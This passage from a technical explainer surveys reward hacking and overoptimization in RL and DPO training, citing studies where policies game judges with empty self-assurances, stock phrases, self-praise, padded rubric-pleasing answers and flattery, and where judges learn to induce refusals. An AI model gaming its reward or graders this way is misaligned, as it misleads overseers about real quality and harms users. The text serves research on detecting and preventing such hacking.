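*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this calculation to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. They all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The sample deliberately included many items that people disagree about, which probably made errors more common. But the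 effective number of judges was also about 2 on a test where they chose the better of two responses.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal the errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that two different situations can produce identical scores. In one, long answers are a point better than short ones. In the other, they are no better, but every judge overrates them by a point. Developers can't distinguish these situations by analyzing the scores, so they need evidence beyond the judges' scores, such as human ratings or answers they know to be correct.

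Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to math problems. Averaging their scores reduced score inflation more clearly than it improved the answers chosen. It raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably beat it. The model writing the answers was so weak that for most problems none of its 32 attempts was correct, which left little room for improvement.

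Shared errors also affect what a policy learns. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when AI judges share a doubt, the model trained on their scores learns to refuse, even with a panel of judges. It also finds that a trick tied to one answer stays within the training set, while a trick tied to the form of an answer spreads to new prompts. Held-out prompts can therefore expose only the first kind.

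Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of judges and outside evidence in a longer training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, with a reward based on how likely a judge model was to rate an answer correct. When the model acted as its own judge, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right. Averaging its scores with those of three models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the same assurances raised most of the judges' scores.

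The researchers then returned to a single judge and gave it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and fell slightly but did not collapse when it had only 1%. Even a few known answers did more to prevent reward hacking than three additional judges. However, every problem in this task has a definite answer, and developers have no such answers for most of the requests people make to chatbots.

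## Reward hacking that raises the validation reward

The math model learned to write empty assurances, which raise its reward on any problem. A trick like this raises the training and validation rewards together, so the prompt gap stays near zero while the answers get worse.

Reinforcement learning is also likely to find tricks that work on many prompts early. Suppose a run uses 64 prompts per step from a set of 64,000. A trick that works on only one prompt can earn reward in one step out of 1,000, while a trick that works on every prompt can earn it 64 times in each step. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about rubrics. If many prompts share a criterion such as "well-organized", a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns credit on all of them. The exploits that a policy learns fastest are therefore often ones that held-out prompts can't reveal, because they raise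 the reward on those prompts too.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to reply to counseling patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model fitted to preferences. The reward model's score kept rising in both runs, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies to held-out prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

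Memorized prompts can't explain this. The story run used 32 prompts per step for 200 steps, or 6,400 in total, about half its training set. As in any first pass, each prompt was new to the model, so the training reward was in effect a validation reward, and it didn't reveal the reward hacking.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The classic measurements of this pattern come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton scored pairs of responses with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the labels came from the gold model, its score counted as true quality by definition, and they could measure it as often as they liked.

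The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the gain in gold score with

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly further movement stops paying. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

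d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d

For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, then α/β = 3 and the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 1.48 |
| 14.8 | 218 | 0.91 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes early, and the policy has lost all of its improvement by a KL divergence of about 400. The peak is not visible in the proxy score. At large distances, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so it would about double between the third row and the fourth.

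The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.18, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to one of 106 and raises the gain there to 1.86. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. A KL limit that worked well with one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

The team found a similar rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, where the curve is d × (α − βd). They chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

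One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring a muddled answer about a pothole slightly higher than "A sponge".

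Random noise in the reward model would slow the gold score's rise but not make the score fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so quality rises half as fast as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy leaves the reward model's training data, as with the essay teacher's preference for length. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error caused most of the decline.

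### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues give one, a logarithmic rule, which changes the advice about how far to optimize.

In this argument, the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution. The data give no reason to think a response is better than average if it appears in no comparison. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only some fraction p of those suit a given prompt, so the policy can at most choose the best of about 2pM candidates. The largest of N draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it requires a KL divergence of about log N. Divergence beyond log(2pM) therefore brings no further improvement. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only log 10, or about 2.3.

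To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the peak gold score fitted growth with the square root of log M (R² = 0.992) much better than growth with the square root of M (0.803), but only slightly better than growth with log M (0.990). The results show that the returns to more data diminish sharply, but for that proxy they don't establish the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, not reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. The new law therefore describes how a limit should grow with the data, but developers still have to find the limit by experiment.

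Accuracy on held-out comparisons can mislead developers about AI judges too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories, using labels from a larger gold judge. Some judges reasoned before answering and others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak.

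One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 from the gold judge and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point drop means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. By the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542. But the gold judge also answered directly and had the same kind of training as the direct judges, so it may share some of their preferences. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

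The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the basic pattern as consistent across model sizes and training methods, including DPO.

### A weak judge on held-out prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about validation reward, because they tracked the training judge's score on held-out prompts throughout their runs. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for five passes through either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts.

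The team ran each domain once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. It erred mostly by giving undeserved credit, especially in science, where it did so on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld credit on 4.4%. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains.

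Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 held-out prompts in its domain. The training judge's score on these answers was the validation reward. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored them, as the held-out grader.

Under the weak judge, the validation reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, in both domains. The panel's score for the medical run rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, an outside benchmark with physician-written rubrics, gave a similar picture:

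| Step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy lost 19% of its HealthBench gain after step 200, calculated from Mahmoud and colleagues' checkpoint scores, although they put the loss at 25%. A developer who followed AWS's rule and waited for the validation reward to fall would have trained to the end. The final model was still better than the starting model on both measures, so the main harm was that a long stretch of training made it slightly worse.

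Reward hacking can still raise the validation reward on prompts from a different source if the training judge does the scoring. When Yang and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench's hardest questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In the science domain, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

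### The exploitation rate

A rising validation reward usually mixes real improvement with false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, meaning those it marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

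Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the first. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. The measure leaves out criteria that the judge already credited, so it focuses on what the policy has recently learned. Requiring the panel to be unanimous makes the measure conservative.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit in both domains was false. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable policies did no better with the weak judge in medicine, where those with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same 25-point rise as the smaller one.

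The share of new credits that are false can rise either because there are more false credits or because there are fewer real ones. If 39 of 100 new credits are false early on and 26 of 40 are false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of false credits has fallen. Developers should therefore look at that number as well as the rate.

The team used a language model to sort 53,447 false credits into types. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as a bare list when the criterion asked for an explanation of each item. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions were almost the same in medicine and science, under both judges, and throughout training. This is consistent with the policy exploiting general weaknesses in the judges that recur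 on new prompts, but the evidence is weaker because the team had told the language model to leave out the subject matter when describing each failure.

### When the panel misses the problem too

With the strong judge, the panel's score closely tracked the validation reward, and the HealthBench score improved until almost the end of training. The grader gap was small, and training appeared to have worked on every rubric-based measure.

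Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three panel models to compare the final medical model with the starting model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
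| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the number of incorrect claims rose.

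In the three-gap identity, V − H was small and H − Q was large because the panel graded with the same rubric.

In the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions penalize the habit that the rubrics encouraged, so they may account for some of the reversal. No human raters compared the two models. On HealthBench prompts, where the rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24.

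The stronger judge still led to a smaller decline. In medicine, one of the judges rated the weak-judge model 2.26 points below the starting model overall and the strong-judge model 0.95 points below it. In science, the deficits were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised the self-internalization gap, a check that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can read the rubric.

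At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.1 and −0.8, Δ is −0.3. If training raises the first average to −0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, Δ rises to −0.1. A value near zero means the policy would have written much the same answer without seeing the rubric.

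This works as a measure of progress because answers written with the rubric were good from the start and stayed good during training, so movement toward them usually meant improvement. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38.

In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, both stalled or reversed in the middle of training. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. In weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the validation reward.

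These savings are small, and with only one training seed per setting, it is unclear how much the peaks would move in a repeat run. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated.

The method also needs a written rubric, which an ordinary reward model does not have. Even with a rubric, the method can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model.

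### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers plant a bias in the judge themselves. The reward is

planted reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature

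The feature is a set of particular words, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a specific format. The software records the ordinary score separately from the other part of the reward, so researchers can see when the total rises but the ordinary score does not.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four biases on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The team dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the planted bonus had become a noticeable part of the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

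| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in failures. Features that often appeared in successful responses tended to take over sooner, probably because the policy learned them along with the task. This makes early hacking harder to spot, since the shortcut and the real skill appear together. Six runs are too few to say much more about the relationship.

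The team then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, without seeing the separate parts of the reward. The best agent compared responses from different stages of training and came within 20 steps of the reference onset on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases. Access to the scores did not help. Comparing responses with those from 300 steps earlier makes a habit such as self-praise obvious, even though it may look unremarkable in a single response.

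The planted biases were simple, and each run had only one. The published comparison also covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

CHERRL produced another case in which a separate evaluation did not detect the damage. After training with the self-praise bias, the model's score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that this judge also favored the self-praise.

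### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

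OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results.

The trial with users resembles a validation set because the people and conversations were new. But it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, which are much the same kind of judgment as the new training signal. If people reward flattery during training, other people will probably reward it in a trial. OpenAI did not publish the reward curves, so we can't tell whether the validation reward rose during training or how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal. The account does show that a model can do well with new users and on evaluations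 and still have a failure that nobody has designed a test to catch.

### When reward hacking is also overfitting

Some reward hacking begins with overfitting in the reward model, for example when it learns to favor a phrase that many preferred answers happened to contain. The policy then adds the phrase to all its answers.

The reward model has overfitted to its labels, and the policy has hacked the reward without overfitting to its own prompts. The phrase earns just as much reward on new prompts, so the prompt gap is close to zero even though the problem began with the reward model's overfitting.

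This explains some of the inconsistent vocabulary in the field. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe over-optimization as policies overfitting to the reward model. They attribute it to limited preference data and to the policy changing while the reward model stays fixed. Gao and colleagues use the broader idea of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treat overfitting as a special case in which the measure is the score on a limited sample.

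The best-known curves of over-optimization come from this boundary case. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a gold reward model supplied the labels, so they were correct by definition. Any error in a proxy reward model was therefore a failure to reproduce the gold model's judgments on new responses, either because the proxy was too small or because it had seen too few comparisons. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

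Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run is close to the opposite case. The judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, and the main fault was in the rubric, so more examples of correct grading under the same rubric would not have fixed the problem.

Training a second reward model on fresh comparisons, as in Anthropic's split experiment, can help distinguish overfitting in the first reward model from problems with the raters or instructions.

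Fixing the errors developers have found in a reward model doesn't make it safe to optimize indefinitely. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors they had discovered, but a new policy trained against it still learned to exploit it.

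## Training and validation rewards in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in its standard form the policy generates no responses during training. DPO software plots training and validation rewards, but it calculates them from the probabilities that the policy assigns to responses already in the dataset. These rewards can be high even while the policy's own answers get worse.

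### The implicit reward

The method, which Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem for a reward r:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

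Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The remaining term, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward.

DPO puts the implicit reward into the usual reward model loss. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r,

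margin = β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ]

loss = log(1 + e^−margin)

Developers typically track four averages alongside the loss, on both training pairs and held-out pairs:

- The chosen reward is the mean implicit reward of the chosen responses.
- The rejected reward is the same for the rejected responses.
- The margin is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward.
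- The accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so both rewards and the margin start at zero and the loss starts at 0.693.

### A low loss on an answer that became less likely

Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 and that of the rejected response by 60. The rewards are −2 and −6, the margin is 4 and the loss is about 0.018. The pair counts as correct, but the policy is now about 485 million (e^20) times less likely to give the preferred answer. The loss is the same whenever the two changes differ by 40:

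| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | −20 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.018 |
| −20 | −60 | −2 | −6 | 4 | 0.018 |
| −100 | −140 | −10 | −14 | 4 | 0.018 |

The policy may still favor the rejected response even when the margin is positive. If the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −100, the changes in the second row bring them to −170 and −160. The rejected response is then about 22,000 times more likely than the chosen one, despite the margin of 4. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. It was below 60% on common datasets for most of the well-known preference-trained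 models they tested. Part of the reason is that chosen responses are usually longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. But DPO also corrects few rankings. By the step with the lowest validation loss, a 2.8-billion-parameter model they trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

The chosen reward can fall even as the policy's answers improve. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that if the reference model reproduced the distribution of those responses exactly, the average chosen reward could only fall from zero as the policy moved away from the reference model. In their experiments, the policy's answers first improved as the chosen reward fell, then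 got worse.

When both responses lose probability, it has to go to other responses, and the loss does not control which ones. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking them the opposite way. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so has the lowest possible loss. A policy that gives them 49% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%, even though the labels contain no information about the third answer's quality.

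### What held-out pairs measure

DPO validation scores a fixed set of answers using the policy's own probabilities, which change during training. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy generates a new answer to each validation prompt and a fixed grader scores it. The DPO validation margin therefore measures how well the policy works as a reward model for answers that other models or people wrote. A training margin far above the validation margin shows that this implicit reward model has overfitted to its preference labels. A small gap between the margins is only weak evidence about the answers the policy now generates.

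High accuracy on new preference pairs can be weak evidence that a model trained with DPO will generate good responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Each preference pair contained one valid and one invalid route. After training with the DPO loss, a 1-billion-parameter model distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks. When asked to produce routes, it generated no valid ones, even for the networks in its training set.

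A policy can have a large reward margin and still rarely answer correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one in 10²⁰ chance of answering correctly, the trained policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have only about a two in 10¹⁶ chance.

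Calculating the implicit reward on the policy's own answers would not solve the problem, because the average of β log(π/π_ref) over those answers is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. That average rises as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether the answers improve or turn into gibberish.

To measure a prompt gap comparable to the one in reinforcement learning, developers have to sample the policy's answers to training and held-out prompts and score both sets with an outside grader. The gap could be larger in DPO than in reinforcement learning because the policy trains on the full text of the responses. In Pappu and colleagues' code-completion experiments, identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, led to far more memorization of one set of examples than training against a reward model did.

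### Why margins keep growing

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin rises, however large the margin already is. The gradient that pushes the margin up shrinks from 0.5 per unit of margin at the start to 0.018 at a margin of 4, but it never reaches zero.

If 75% of raters prefer one response, the reward margin that fits their preferences is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by (0.75/0.25)^(1/β), which is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, for β = 0.1. As agreement among raters approaches 100%, the ideal ratio goes to infinity. Most datasets record only one vote per pair, so every preference looks unanimous and nothing stops the margin from growing past 1.1. The same is true of the ordinary reward models that Zhu and colleagues studied, but in DPO the growing margin directly changes the policy's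 outputs.

As margins grow on held-out pairs, the validation loss can worsen even though accuracy holds steady and the mean margin rises. Suppose 70% of the pairs have a margin of 1 and the other 30% have a margin of −1. If further training multiplies every margin by four, accuracy stays at 70% and the mean margin rises from 0.4 to 1.6. But the validation loss doubles, from 0.61 to 1.22, because the margins on the incorrectly ranked pairs are now much more negative.

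Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in response. As Rafailov and colleagues summarize their argument, a loss that always rewards a larger margin doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint. If the data seem to call for an infinite margin, the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a quadratic one:

IPO loss = (margin − 1)²

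The loss is lowest at a margin of 1. A pair with a margin of 4, as in the earlier example, has a loss of 9, and training pushes its margin back down. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the two changes in log-probability differ by 10. IPO limits only this difference, so a policy that lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 20 and that of the rejected answer by 30 meets the target exactly, even though it is much less likely than the reference model to give the preferred answer.

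### Quality can peak within the first pass

Rafailov and colleagues tested how long DPO training keeps improving a policy's answers. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1. They tried seven values of β. At several points during training, the policy summarized posts from an evaluation set, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

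All three methods showed over-optimization. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after about 25% of the first pass through the data and got worse after that. The policy had not yet trained on any pair twice, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline.

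The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. IPO generally kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO over-optimized little or not at all. Limiting the margin therefore seems to help, though the evidence comes mainly from one summarization task. A length penalty did not solve the problem, which suggests the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

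Neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss showed which checkpoints were good. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found a later peak. They trained several models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses from many language models, and compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. So the peak does not always come after a quarter of a pass, and its timing probably depends on the data, the model and the strength of the updates.

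Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss selected a worse checkpoint than the best one available. In a one-pass run by Chen and colleagues, the win rate began to fall while the loss on test pairs was still improving, so waiting for that loss to rise would have stopped training too late. In supervised training, stopping at the lowest validation loss can instead be too early. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that validation loss was lowest near step 600 for three versions of an agent, but two of them performed best on real tasks at step 1,396. For its DPO stage, the team selected checkpoints by accuracy on a development set instead of by loss.

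### Implicit and explicit reward models

The validation margin treats the policy as a reward model, so its value depends partly on how good a reward model the policy is. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, the ordinary kind that output a score. They trained both on the same preference data, starting from the same language models.

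On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On test data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across five such settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The settings included new kinds of prompts, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts, and familiar prompts with answers from a different language model.

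The last of these is especially relevant to DPO, because a trained policy also produces answers unlike those in its dataset. A validation set from the same source as that dataset would not reveal the weakness. Lin and colleagues tested its effect by continuing to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on its own new answers, using one of the two reward models to pick the preferred ones. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

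Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two models calculate a reward. An explicit model scores an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's individual tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of others. If the chosen answer begins with "Yes", training raises the probability of "Yes" and may lower that of "Absolutely", even though both express agreement.

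To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both were 100% accurate on the original phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit model prefer the wrong meaning when the words changed.

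The differences were smaller on realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on math and code, so they don't always generalize worse. The first row also conflicts with the result of Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on data from the same source. The two studies used different models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. Reliance on particular words is a good explanation for failures on paraphrases, but Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better on entirely new subjects.

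### Which validation metric to use

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the right measure. They require an evaluation to give a higher score to an answer that people are more likely to prefer, and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Margins and accuracies on fixed pairs fail the second because they count answers the policy may almost never give. A policy can improve its ranking of two answers in the dataset while shifting most of its probability to a worse answer outside the dataset, which lowers both the loss and the win rate.

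Collecting new pairs from the current policy doesn't fully solve this, because the DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts preferences, and better predictions don't always mean better answers. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by a metric other than loss. Their proof shows that developers should measure win rate, but in practice that measurement depends on a judge, which can be biased.

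Measuring win rate also requires generating and judging new answers at every checkpoint, so researchers have looked for substitutes that take less work. *AMaPO* (2025) tracks training with ranking accuracy and describes it as a predictor of performance within a certain range of KL divergence. The evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, so developers cannot rely on it to detect the decline.

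The chosen reward was more useful for Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, a study of a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the agent's own successful and failed attempts and tried 16 DPO configurations. Three of them show the pattern:

| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
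|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
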